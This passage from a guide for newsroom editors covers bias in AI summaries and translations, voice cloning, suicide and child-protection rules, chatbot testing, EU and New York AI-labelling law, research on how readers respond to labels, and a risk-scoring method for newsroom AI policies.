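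The ratings for fear agreed with human judgement only 74% of the time, so some of these changes, in both directions, are probably rating errors. The researchers' own reading of the summaries is more useful to an editor. They examined 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three summaries all did. Usually the summary had turned a long, qualified account into a few blunt claims. One article began by saying that a fire was under control and then explained when it had started, while its summaries began with the fire breaking out. The summaries kept all the facts, but a reader who lived nearby would have found them more frightening.

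A calmer summary isn't always fairer. If former pupils accuse a school of ignoring abuse, their anger is part of the news, and a summary that removes it can make the complaint look minor. Summaries also treated political articles unevenly, softening 41% of those favourable to Republicans but 23% of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues attribute this partly to the articles themselves, since praise often lies in the framing, which a summary drops, while criticism is often the story itself. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because Edge described its summary as "neutral" more than three times as often for pro-Republican articles as for pro-Democratic ones.

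Earlier models showed similar shifts. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models, all now obsolete, summarise 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. The overall sentiment changed in 22% to 26% of cases, with neutral interviews becoming negative nearly as often as the reverse. In 4% to 6% of cases, the summary relied noticeably on the opening of the interview, which matters when a speaker apologises or withdraws a remark near the end. In their tests, one effective remedy was to have the model summarise the beginning, middle and end separately and then join the parts, which a newsroom can do with any tool.

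### Stereotypes in summaries and translations

A summariser can treat groups differently by keeping details about some that it omits about others. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, tested the model that Apple runs on its devices. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the researchers wrote 200 news stories, made four versions of each that differed only in the main character's ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times. The summaries mentioned the ethnicity of white characters 53% of the time, Black characters 64%, Hispanic characters 86% and Asian characters 89%.

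None of those mentions was false, but a reader of many such summaries would learn that a suspect was Hispanic far more often than that a suspect was white, and might draw a conclusion about crime that the stories don't support. Britain's Editors' Code of Practice, which most of the country's newspapers follow, requires them to leave out a person's race, religion, disability or sexual orientation unless it is genuinely relevant to the story. An editor can apply this rule to a single summary, but unequal treatment of groups, like the male pronouns in the BBC's translation example, shows only across many summaries.

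The same model also added associations that were not in the text. The researchers built more than 70,000 short texts in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. The model assigned the pronoun to one of them 77% of the time, and two-thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as a female nurse and a male surgeon. In 900 texts about other social groups, it invented a link 15% of the time. One of these texts did not specify which of two clients had tested positive for something, but the summary said it was the gay client.

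These texts were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates would be much lower for ordinary news. A smaller Google model made such links only 6% of the time, which suggests that a newsroom can reduce the problem by comparing tools. Real stories contain similar ambiguity, though, especially early crime reports, before police have explained who did what.

A translation sometimes has to specify a person's sex when the original does not. English and Basque can describe a nurse without revealing the person's sex, but Spanish normally requires *enfermero* or *enfermera*. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) measured which forms models use when the text gives no clue. Two of them, including Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, used the masculine about 85% of the time. One trained to follow instructions did better, using feminine forms about 25% of the time. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless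 Language* (2026), every system that translated from Basque used masculine forms more often for neutral job titles, though how much more often varied with the job. *ConGA* (2026) found that two models translating from English also defaulted to the masculine.

When a translation tool guesses a person's sex in a news story, the result is often a factual error about a real person. If a woman dies in a fire and the English report calls her "a nurse", her relatives may read in the Spanish version that a man died. The reporter usually knows the person's sex, so the simplest fix is to give the tool that information along with the text and have a reader of the target language check the translation. If nobody knows, the translator can rephrase the sentence so that it doesn't specify a sex.

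### Recreating a real person's voice

The words can be authentic and the delivery false. Producers at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) were making a series about the crimes of Rolf Harris, an Australian entertainer and convicted paedophile who has since died. They considered using AI to recreate his voice reading some of his own letters. Sashka Koloff, the ABC's standards editor, told CJR which questions the broadcaster asked:

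- How comfortable are we with this?
- How could we do it ethically?
- How would we tell the audience?
- Could what they see mislead or confuse them, and how would that affect their trust?

The producers decided against it and used real recordings of Harris instead.

There was a case for using AI to voice Harris's letters. He wrote them, his manner helped him win people's trust, and the programme could have told viewers that the voice was artificial. But a voice adds meaning that a letter doesn't contain. The software, or a producer adjusting it, would have determined whether Harris sounded sorry, and viewers would have tended to take that as evidence of how he felt. Clips also circulate online without the programme's explanation. In *Roadrunner*, a 2021 documentary about the late chef Anthony Bourdain, the director used AI to voice a few lines Bourdain had written, and viewers learned of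 it only from the director's interviews.

The ABC's questions, as Koloff reported them, concern the broadcaster and its audience. For a story like this one, a newsroom should add a question about the victims. Real recordings of their abuser can distress them too, but a synthetic version of his voice would have spoken sentences that nobody had heard him say. An actor can read the letters without being mistaken for Harris.

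To synthesise a living person's voice, a newsroom needs consent that names the text and the purpose. A presenter who agrees to let a synthetic version of their voice read the weather hasn't agreed to let it report a child's death in the same cheerful tone. Meeting the legal duty to label such audio doesn't settle whether anyone should make it.

### What the existing codes already rule out

Press codes on death, suicide and children apply to everything a newspaper publishes, whichever tool produced it. Research supports the rules on suicide. A 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ*, led by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, found that suicides rose by about 13% in the period after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. When reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%.

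An AI tool summarising an inquest report on a suicide may put the method in the first line, because the report describes it at length. It may also name a single cause, such as a lost job. World Health Organization guidance warns against this because suicide nearly always has several causes. If asked to add a helpline, the tool can make up the number or give one from another country.

| Subject | What the codes ask | How an AI tool can break the rule | Tasks to rule out |
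|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Avoid excessive detail about the method | Puts the method or a single cause in the headline | Automatic headlines, alerts and social media posts |
| Children | Don't identify a child who is a victim or witness in a sex case | Combines a school, an age and a parent's job from separate articles | Automatic profiles; generated or altered faces and voices |
| Grief | Publish with sensitivity | Adds a poll, a joke or an invented tribute | Automatic extras beside the story; messages "from" the dead person |
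| Graphic material | Show it only if the context justifies it | Invents injuries, or picks the most violent frame of a video | Generated pictures of real deaths; automatic choice of stills |

The rule on children needs particular care with archive tools. Three old articles may each have protected the same child by leaving out a different detail. A tool asked to summarise the case can put all the details together in one paragraph, and the reporter may not realise that no earlier article had done so.

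Banning AI from these stories altogether would go too far. A reporter can still use it to transcribe an inquest or find a page in the evidence, provided the material is allowed in that tool. It can also check a finished draft for details such as a suicide method or a child's school. It is less reliable at noticing a missing helpline, since models are much worse at spotting omissions.

### Chatbots that answer readers directly

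Editors can't review each answer a newsroom chatbot gives, so they have to do their work before launch and between answers. Chat Migrante, Factchequeado's Spanish-language chatbot, shows how much work this takes. Since March 2025, people have used it on WhatsApp to ask about visas, residency or their rights if immigration officers detain them. A wrong answer could lead somebody to miss a deadline or go to the wrong office.

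The editorial team updates its restricted set of sources every week (Factchequeado, 2025). The chatbot gives general information, tells users that it does not replace an immigration lawyer, and stores no personal data. Factchequeado chose Botalite, a Spanish company, as the supplier partly because European data protection rules apply to it. According to the Reuters Institute, Factchequeado also negotiated regular automated tests by Botalite, in addition to its own staff's fortnightly evaluations.

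*ChatMigrante*, the project's Online Journalism Awards entry, claims that this design ensures accurate answers. This claim is too strong because Politico's tool invented material while drawing on Politico's own journalism, and neither the entry nor the launch announcement gives an error rate.

A chatbot should also refuse to answer questions that its documents don't cover and requests for advice on a particular legal case or medical symptom. The refusal should direct the person somewhere useful. Factchequeado (2026) reports that its general chatbot forwards the questions it can't answer to the editorial team, which writes new material in response. If somebody writes about wanting to die, a fixed message written by a person should replace the model's answer and immediately direct them to a helpline.

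Before launch, staff can test the chatbot with real questions from readers, questions it should refuse, and versions of both with spelling mistakes or false assumptions. If it gives no dangerous answers to 100 test questions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At 2,000 questions a week, that would mean up to 60 dangerous answers weekly. To lower the upper limit to one in a thousand, the newsroom needs about 3,000 tests with no dangerous answers, which only software can run at reasonable cost. People still need to judge whether an answer is cruel or confusing.

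Testing a chatbot has to continue after launch because correct answers can become outdated. If an immigration form changes on a random day and only a fortnightly evaluation would catch the outdated answer, the error lasts a week on average. If 50 people a day ask about the form, about 350 get bad advice. Updating the chatbot's documents weekly shortens the delay, and a reporter who covers the change can shorten it further by telling whoever runs the chatbot the same day.

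Reader complaints are a poor substitute for testing a chatbot. Martin Schori, the former director of AI and innovation at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told CJR that the paper's chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions without a single email about it. Readers may well be content, but people who don't know an answer is wrong have no reason to complain.

Finally, somebody must be able to turn the chatbot off. Jane Barrett, head of product at Reuters, told CJR that the agency always keeps a "kill switch" for its AI tools. For a public chatbot, at least one person on every shift should have the authority to use it without asking a manager, and a plain page with phone numbers should replace the chatbot. Warning people who have already had a wrong answer is harder. A service that stores no personal data, as Chat Migrante promises, protects its users from the authorities but probably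 can't contact them, so it has to publish the correction where they are likely to see it.

### A tone check

Editors can run this check on any AI-assisted story about a death, a crime or an illness, after somebody has verified the facts:

1. Would a relative learn something painful here that other readers don't need?
2. Does the wording blame anyone before a court or inquest has?
3. Does it mention a nationality, illness or other characteristic that has no bearing on the story?
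4. Which qualifications from the source have gone, and what has moved to the top?
5. Does any word tell readers what to feel?
6. What will appear beside the story, including pictures, polls, adverts and alerts?

Take an invented example. A reporter's notes contain a police statement that a 19-year-old cyclist died on Tuesday after a collision with a van on Mill Lane. The driver, 34, stopped and is helping officers, who are investigating the cause and want to hear from witnesses. The notes also record that he is Polish and was not hurt, that a paramedic described the cyclist's injuries, and that a resident who arrived afterwards saw no helmet. An AI tool turns the notes into this:

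"Teen cyclist crushed to death in Mill Lane horror. A 19-year-old who was not wearing a helmet died on Tuesday after riding into the path of a van. The Polish driver, 34, escaped unhurt. The tragedy has reignited fears over the town's dangerous roads."

| Wording | Do the notes support it? | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "crushed to death" | Yes | The family doesn't need to read it, and other readers lose nothing without it |
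| "horror" | It is a judgement, not a fact | Tells readers what to feel |
| "was not wearing a helmet" | No; the resident arrived later and saw none | Lost qualification, and it blames the cyclist |
| "riding into the path of" | No | Decides the cause before the police have |
| "Polish" | Yes | Irrelevant, and could bring abuse on the driver |
| "escaped unhurt" | Yes | Makes him sound lucky to get away with it |
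| "reignited fears" | No | Fabricated |

Checking the claims would remove the references to the helmet, the path of the van and the fears, but the headline would still be about a crushed teenager and a Polish driver who escaped. The editor's version could read: "A 19-year-old cyclist died on Tuesday after a collision with a van on Mill Lane. The van driver, a 34-year-old man, stopped at the scene and is helping police, who are investigating the cause and have asked witnesses to contact them."

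For the sixth question, the editor turns off automatic polls and alerts for the page and checks that it won't carry a car advert. Before adding the cyclist's name or photograph, the reporter confirms with the police that the family has been told.

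## Labelling AI-made material

After checking the facts and tone of an AI-assisted story, an editor still has to decide whether to tell readers that AI was used. European Union law has required labels on some AI-made material since 2 August 2026. Elsewhere, publishers mostly choose for themselves. People say in surveys that they want labels, but in experiments they often trust a labelled story less, even when it is accurate.

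### What the EU rule requires

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires labels on deepfakes and some published text. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles real people, places or events, and that somebody could wrongly take as genuine. The publisher has to label it even if an editor has checked it. AI-generated or AI-altered text needs a label if it is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. It doesn't need one if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

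The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets the rule, but they do not bind the courts. The Commission interprets "public interest" widely, to include town council decisions, health, consumer safety and any cultural development that people might debate. Text behind a paywall still counts as published, but a chatbot's answer to one user does not. Article 50(1) separately requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A newspaper that builds its own chatbot and launches it under its own name is the provider.

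The deployer is responsible for labelling. For a news story, the deployer is the publishing company, not the reporter, even when a freelancer runs the tool under the company's control. A publisher outside the EU is covered if it directs its output to people there, and the Commission counts posting a deepfake on the open internet as directing it to them.

A publisher may not have to label AI-made pages that it buys in. Under the guidelines, a company that orders an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, if a newspaper unknowingly printed an AI-written supplement, as the *Chicago Sun-Times* did, the duty to label it would probably fall on the syndicator or its freelancer, not the newspaper.

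National regulators can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### What counts as review

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by people who know the subject, including, at a minimum, fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the substance, and uses that power in practice. A spell-check is not enough, nor is an edit by a second AI system followed by a person's quick look at the grammar, nor a written policy by itself.

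The exception also lapses if someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has approved the copy. If a producer asks a chatbot to shorten an approved story and publishes the result, the story needs a label or a second review.

The test is based on the work done rather than the result, so a story can qualify for the exception and still contain errors that careful reviewers missed.

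### What publishers have to show

Publishers don't have to tell readers that AI was involved in text that qualifies for the exception, but readers must be able to find out who is responsible for it. The Commission expects the name and contact details of the responsible person, role or company to be easy to find, for example on a website's legal page or in a printed newspaper's imprint.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes what a label should look like when material needs one. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. Signatories use either an official EU icon or their own label built around the capital letters "AI". The EU icon comes in three versions, one with the word "generated", one with "modified" and one with neither. The versions with a word were easier to notice and understand in user tests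 in several member states.

Readers have to be able to notice the label without clicking on anything. It can go near the headline of a text or in the top right corner of a picture. A video needs the label at the start and at least after every advertising break, and at regular intervals where possible, because people join late and share clips. Sound recordings need a short spoken notice at the beginning. If AI wrote only part of an article, the publisher can label only that part.

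A notice in the terms of use doesn't satisfy the rule. The invisible mark that AI companies embed in their tools' output doesn't satisfy it either, because people need special software to detect it.

The European Commission (2026) counts 192 signatories to the part of the Code meant for deployers. About a dozen are news publishers, mostly Greek and Lithuanian, such as Delfi and 15min. Publishers that haven't signed have the same legal duties but must show another way that they meet them.

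### The dispute over paperwork

The Code's first draft, from December 2025, was much more demanding for publishers that relied on the review exception. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, they would have had to keep logs identifying the human reviewer and the date of approval.

In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected to the paperwork publishers would need to use the exception written for them. They listed further items in the draft, including an overview of the newsroom's measures for prior review and a reference to the final version of each text. They argued that editors already answer for their output under national law and press ethics, and that requiring the paperwork could let a regulator indirectly supervise editorial decisions. They wanted the rule to presume that media with a legally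 responsible editor exercise editorial control.

The final Code, published on 10 June 2026, gave them most of this. Media companies already subject to editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that names the responsible person and describes how they organise review, but even they do not have to document the review of individual texts. The Code also explicitly protects journalists' sources.

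The unions were right that a log of who approved which investigation, and when, would be useful to a government looking for a leak. But the change makes the exception hard to police. A publisher that never reviews its AI copy can cite its procedures as easily as one that checks every claim, and a regulator has no routine record to check those procedures against. A source record kept for the newsroom's own use fills part of the gap, because an editor can produce it if somebody challenges a story and otherwise keep it private.

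### Five items under the rule

| Item | Does it need a label? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written story about a public matter, lightly edited | Yes if the editor only tidied the wording; no if the editor checked the facts | Whether anyone examined the substance |
| AI summary of a council story, unreviewed | Yes | Nobody reviewed it |
| Presenter's cloned voice reading the news | Yes | It imitates a real person, and review is no exception |
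| AI illustration | Yes if it could pass for a photograph; no if it is plainly a drawing | Whether the audience could take it as real |
| Colour correction that altered politicians' faces | Yes | The faces are false, whatever the tool was for |

Whether an editor has reviewed an AI draft depends on how much they checked, not how many words they changed. An editor who checks all 20 claims in a story has reviewed it, even if they alter only one comma. Rewriting the opening for style without looking at a source doesn't count as review. The guidelines don't say how much checking is enough, so it is unclear whether an editor who had time to check only four of the 20 claims has reviewed the story.

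The unreviewed council summary is one of the Commission's examples. A summary of an ordinary football match might fall outside the public interest test, but labelling every automatic summary, which the software can do, would be easier than sorting them by subject.

The guidelines also list cloned podcast presenters discussing the news as an example of a deepfake. This applies even if the presenter agreed or a journalist wrote the script. It is less clear whether a synthetic voice that copies nobody counts. The Act refers to "existing" persons, but the Commission includes people who could plausibly exist, so a voice that listeners would take for a human newsreader probably needs a label too.

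On the same reading, a photorealistic illustration of a crowded hospital corridor needs a label even if the hospital doesn't exist. A court might take "existing" more literally, but a newspaper has little reason to risk a fine over a picture that misleads its readers anyway. A lighter rule for art and satire allows the notice to go in the credits or beside the work. The ordinary rule applies to material that is purely informative or both informative and creative.

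Colour correction is the hardest AI edit to catch. In 2025 the Norwegian local newspaper Smaalenenes Avis used a picture in which an AI colour correction had altered politicians' faces. The Commission normally treats colour correction, noise reduction and lighting adjustments as too minor to create a deepfake. But the edit is judged by its effect on the viewer, whatever the publisher intended, and readers take a politician's altered face in a news photograph for the real one.

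The rule didn't apply to that picture, because Norway is outside the EU and the duty had not yet begun. Norway was then preparing to bring the AI Act into its own law, and its press organisations supported this in principle, according to Norsk Presseforbund's *Høring* (2025). If a newspaper in the EU published such a picture today, an "AI modified" label would meet the legal duty, but it would be a poor solution, because readers still wouldn't know what the politicians looked like and the newsroom has the original. The picture desk can prevent the problem by comparing the corrected file with the original at full size, paying most attention to faces. The newsroom also needs this check to know whether a picture requires a label.

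### New York's FAIR News Act

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), which the state legislature has passed, would require a conspicuous label at the top of any news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI, or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. The bill covers weather, traffic, sport and entertainment as well as news, in every medium, if people can access the material in New York.

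Human review does not affect the bill's labelling requirement, so an AI-written story that an editor has checked line by line would usually need a label in New York but not in the EU. The bill's original version, also published by the New York State Senate, required someone with the power to change or stop AI material to review it. It also barred employers from using AI to cut jobs or hours. The final text keeps only the labelling requirement, although its preamble still declares a state interest in preserving human news work.

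The bill's only exception is for content eligible for copyright registration. A story that a reporter substantially rewrote from an AI draft would probably not need a label, so the exception could cover a large share of AI-assisted journalism. It is also hard to apply, because copyright covers only the human-written parts of an article and the bill doesn't explain how to treat an article that mixes human and AI writing.

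New York's test gives different results from the EU's for some of the five items. A cartoon made from a single prompt would need a label in New York but not in the EU. The photograph with the altered faces probably wouldn't need one in New York, because a photographer took it and the picture as a whole would still be eligible for copyright. Whether the cloned voice needs a label there might depend on whether "content" means the reporter's script or the sound. The EU's test is better for all three because it is based on whether somebody could be deceived.

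The state's attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and to impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. These penalties are far smaller than the EU's maximum fines, but they could add up to a large sum for a small site that published many unlabelled items.

The R Street Institute objects in *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) that the bill never defines "substantially" and would make editors answer a copyright question about every item. It expects cautious newsrooms to label everything or give up AI, and the smallest to be worst affected. It also cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. A label is a much smaller intrusion than a reply, but it would still make a newspaper print words the state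 has chosen.

The Senate passed the FAIR News Act by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads To Hochul For Signature* (2026). The votes took place on 4 and 5 June. The Writers Guild of America, a union, backed the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it by 1 October, and seems not to have done so by early December. If she signed it on 31 December, it would take effect on 1 March 2027.

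Governor Hochul may not sign the FAIR News Act, even though it passed almost unanimously. On 20 November she vetoed another bill that had passed almost unanimously, which would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. She criticised its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and raised concerns about free speech (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The FAIR News Act is narrower because it applies only to the media, but courts protect the press more strongly than software.

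### What labels do to readers

In 2024 the American project Trusting News surveyed more than 6,000 people through local newsrooms, and about 94% wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. The figure for the general public may be lower, because the respondents had chosen to answer a newsroom's questions about AI.

In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2025), Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed 1,483 Americans news articles written by AI, with or without a label disclosing this. People who saw the label considered the news less trustworthy, although they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or fair. The drop in trust was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. It largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources used to produce it.

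Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found a similar penalty for headlines in 2024, in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The label had this effect whether the headline was true or false, and even when a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants mostly assumed that the label meant AI had done everything without supervision, which is rarely true in a newsroom.

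Other work finds that labels don't make people respond less favourably to AI-written material. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how persuasive the message was, how accurate people judged it to be, or whether they would share it.

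The two results may differ because readers have little to judge in a headline and so rely on the label, while a full argument gives them reasons to weigh. "Expert AI model" is also a more flattering description than "AI-generated". Newsrooms probably can't rely on a label to make readers resist an AI-written opinion piece.

Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans, published in 2025. Every label they tried reduced belief in the claim the image supported. Labels that only disclosed the use of AI, without warning that the image might mislead, did little to change how likely people were to engage with the post.

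A video can influence people even when they know it is fake. In a 2026 paper, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky reported three experiments in which they showed a total of 673 people deepfake videos of someone appearing to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings that the video was fake weakened its influence but didn't remove it, and some participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession. A newspaper that uses AI to reconstruct a suspect's confession may therefore leave readers thinking the suspect confessed, even if it labels the reconstruction correctly.

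There is less evidence on how labels affect reading. In a 2024 experiment led by Gilardi, 599 Swiss participants gave equal quality ratings to articles written by journalists, rewritten by AI or produced entirely by AI. When the researchers then revealed the AI's role, participants who had read the AI versions were more willing to go on reading than those given the journalists' versions, perhaps out of curiosity. They were no more willing to read AI news in future.

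Nearly all these studies record what people say they would do. Filipe Campante and colleagues described an exception in 2025, a field experiment at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that tested awareness of AI rather than labels. Some readers did an exercise that showed how hard it is to tell AI images from real ones. Their trust in news, including the Süddeutsche, fell slightly. But their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5% at first, and five months later slightly more of them had kept their subscriptions. A drop in a trust score after a label therefore doesn't prove that a newspaper will lose readers.

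### Labelling everything or only what could mislead

The best argument for labelling every use of AI is that publishers don't get to decide when a label is needed. Under the EU exception, the company that saves money by using AI also decides whether its review was good enough to leave off the label. A universal rule removes that conflict of interest. It also lets readers who object to AI for any reason, including its effect on jobs, act on their objection.

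In a 2020 study of fact-checking warnings, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Labelling only some AI-made material could also make readers trust the unlabelled material more. If 9% of articles contain AI text and publishers label 3.5% of those, roughly the rates in the Maryland audit, an article without a label still has an 8.7% chance of containing AI text. A missing label may therefore reassure readers even though it barely lowers the chance that they are reading AI text.

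Labelling every use of AI would also fail. If labels cover transcription, spelling suggestions and archive searches, they will soon appear on most stories, and readers won't know whether a label means that AI generated the photograph or only transcribed an interview. Many will assume that AI wrote the whole of a labelled article, as Altay and Gilardi's participants did, and the publishers who disclose most honestly will suffer for it.

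It makes more sense to label material that could mislead, and to define that more broadly than the EU does. Readers can be misled about who is speaking to them as well as about the facts. A reader of a personal essay or a restaurant review assumes that the writer had the experience. An advice column's AI-written reply to a worried parent should also carry a label, even if an editor has approved every word, though Article 50(4) would not require one. The parent might reasonably prefer that the newspaper hadn't used AI. A reporter's use of a transcription program misleads nobody, and the newsroom can disclose it on a general page about its use of AI.

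The EU's labelling exception for reviewed text is defensible for ordinary news, such as a checked summary of a budget report, because readers mainly need it to be right. But outsiders can't see whether the review took place. Newsrooms can make the exception more credible by publishing the results of their own sample checks.

### Vague and specific wording

In 2023 Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China which terms fitted different kinds of content. People associated "AI generated" and "Generated with an AI tool" with how content was made, whether or not it was misleading, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with deception. A label therefore needs to suit its purpose. "Manipulated" would be unfair on an AI translation that has been checked, and "AI generated" is too mild for a forged video that a newspaper shows in order to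 debunk it.

In 2024, photographers complained that Meta's vague "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs after minor edits. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which does not imply that AI made the picture but gives even less information about what was done to it.

| Wording | What a reader learns | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "May contain AI-generated content" | Nothing definite | Fits every article, and probably fails the EU rule, which requires disclosure that AI did make or alter the material |
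| "Made with AI" | AI had some part in it | Could mean a colour correction or an invented scene |
| "AI-generated" | AI produced it | Suggests that nobody checked it |
| "AI translated this article from Danish. Our Copenhagen editor checked it against the original." | What the tool did and who checked the result | Is false if the editor skipped the check |

Detailed AI disclosures can lower readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Pooja Prajod and colleagues had 40 people read political and lifestyle stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust scores and subscription choices fell only with the detailed version. Both versions led people to check the sources more often, especially the detailed one. About two-thirds still preferred the detailed version. A study of 40 people can show a large effect but could miss a smaller one from the one-line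 disclosure.

This seems to conflict with Toff and Simon, whose readers recovered their trust when they got more information. But that information was a list of sources, which gives readers a reason to believe the article, while a long account of what the AI did gives them more to worry about. A newsroom can use both findings by putting one specific line at the top, with links to the sources and a fuller account. The Code allows this if the line is visible without a click.

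The specific line should state what AI did and what a person did. The label on an unreviewed summary might read: "AI-generated summary. No journalist has checked it. The full story is below." If an editor would be embarrassed to publish the statement that no journalist has checked it, someone should check the summary. For the cloned presenter, a spoken notice could be: "You are hearing an AI copy of Anna Berg's voice. Our reporters wrote the script." The producer should repeat the notice after each break, because people who tune in partway through may otherwise think Anna Berg is in the studio.

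## Writing a guideline that journalists can use

Labels and source records are only useful if journalists know when to use them. A newsroom needs a written guideline that sets out which uses of AI it allows, on what conditions, and who decides. Many newsrooms don't have one, and many others have written down their values without telling a reporter on deadline what to do.

### What existing policies contain

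For its 2026 briefing, CNTI reviewed 30 research articles on AI rules in journalism. Three of these, all peer-reviewed, analysed a total of 97 of newsrooms' own policies and style guides. One of the three, *Policies in Parallel?* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2025), compared 52 news organisations in 12 countries.

The policies are similar in asking journalists to be open about using AI, supervise the tools and verify the output, but few explain how to do this or who makes sure it happens. Some allow "appropriate" use without defining it. Older rules on photo editing had the same weakness, because journalists and editors could disagree about what counted as "excessive" retouching.

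Quanta Magazine's policy defines generative AI and explains that the same technology runs transcription, captioning and translation services, as well as a lot of image-editing software. A writer who reads it knows that a transcription app counts as AI, which isn't obvious to someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot.

CNTI found even less practical guidance on choosing which tools to buy. The policies focus on what a tool produces, so a newsroom could follow its policy and still use a translation program that refers to every doctor as a man. Nearly all the early policies came from richer countries, and later ones borrowed from them. A rule that lets reporters work from an automatic transcript may be safe in English but risky in a language that the tool transcribes badly.

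Nobody seems to have a current figure for how many newsrooms have an AI policy. In late 2024, about 80% of 221 journalists in the Global South told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that their newsroom had none, but CNTI thinks that share has almost certainly changed. Russell and colleagues looked at 100 American newspapers that had published AI-flagged articles and found that only 7 had a public AI policy, though others may have had an internal one.

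Having a policy is not enough. According to Claudia Báez, large Latin American news organisations often write formal frameworks that rarely become part of daily work.

### Sorting uses by risk

A newsroom can begin by listing what its staff already do with AI, including on personal accounts. At Sahan Journal, a non-profit newsroom in Minnesota, two people drafted the guideline after asking each department head which tools the team used and what it wanted to try. They then showed the draft to all staff, according to CJR.

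The next step is to sort the list. The American broadcaster NPR recommends AI for some tasks that are "hard to do but easy to verify", a phrase that OpenNews' *Creating a Public AI Policy for Your Newsroom* quotes from its ethics guidelines. This is a good first test, but it leaves out what happens when verification fails. A fuller method is to score each use from 0 to 2 on three questions:

- **Can a journalist trace the output?** Score 0 if the source is already in the newsroom, such as a recording or a dataset, 1 if some statements may come from elsewhere, and 2 if the tool offers nothing to check against.
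- **Could an error defame somebody or expose them to harm?** Score 0 if that is very unlikely, 1 if it could happen occasionally, and 2 if the material usually involves accusations, victims or confidential sources.
- **Does the output reach the public without review?** Score 0 if it stays inside the newsroom, 1 if a named person checks it before publication, and 2 if nobody does.

The newsroom allows a use that scores 0 or 1, sets conditions for 2 or 3, and forbids anything from 4 upwards.

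| Use | Trace | Harm | Unreviewed | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing an on-the-record interview | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Allow |
| Suggesting headlines for a finished story | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Allow if the copy editor compares the headline with the story |
| Publishing automatic weather summaries from a forecaster's data | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Allow with a label and monthly sampling; use official warnings word for word |
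| Drafting a council story from the reporter's notes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Allow if a second person checks every claim and the reporter adds the quotations |
| Sending automatic phone alerts about crime stories | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Forbid |
| Asking a chatbot what a politician said and attributing the answer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Forbid; the tool may help to find the speech |

The scores are useful partly because they show what to change. If an editor approves each crime alert before it goes out, the third score falls to 1 and the total to 3, so the newsroom can allow the alerts with conditions.

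The cut-offs and some of the scores are matters of judgement. Two editors can score the list separately, then discuss the uses they disagree on. If a use covers both recipes and murder trials, they should score it for the murder trials or split it in two.

This method doesn't account for work that people expect journalists to do themselves. Suppose a tool writes an opinion piece from a columnist's own arguments, using facts she has already checked, and an editor reads it before publication. This use scores 0, 0 and 1, so the newsroom would allow it without conditions. Many editors and readers would object, because they expect a columnist to write her own column.

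### Whether AI may write

Most newsrooms that have AI policies explicitly ban generative AI for writing and creating images, according to CJR. The *Financial Times* does not allow anyone to use it to write text for publication without approval. Ars Technica permits AI-generated material only if it is clearly labelled and used to demonstrate something. The *Sydney Morning Herald* does not allow AI to write stories for publication.

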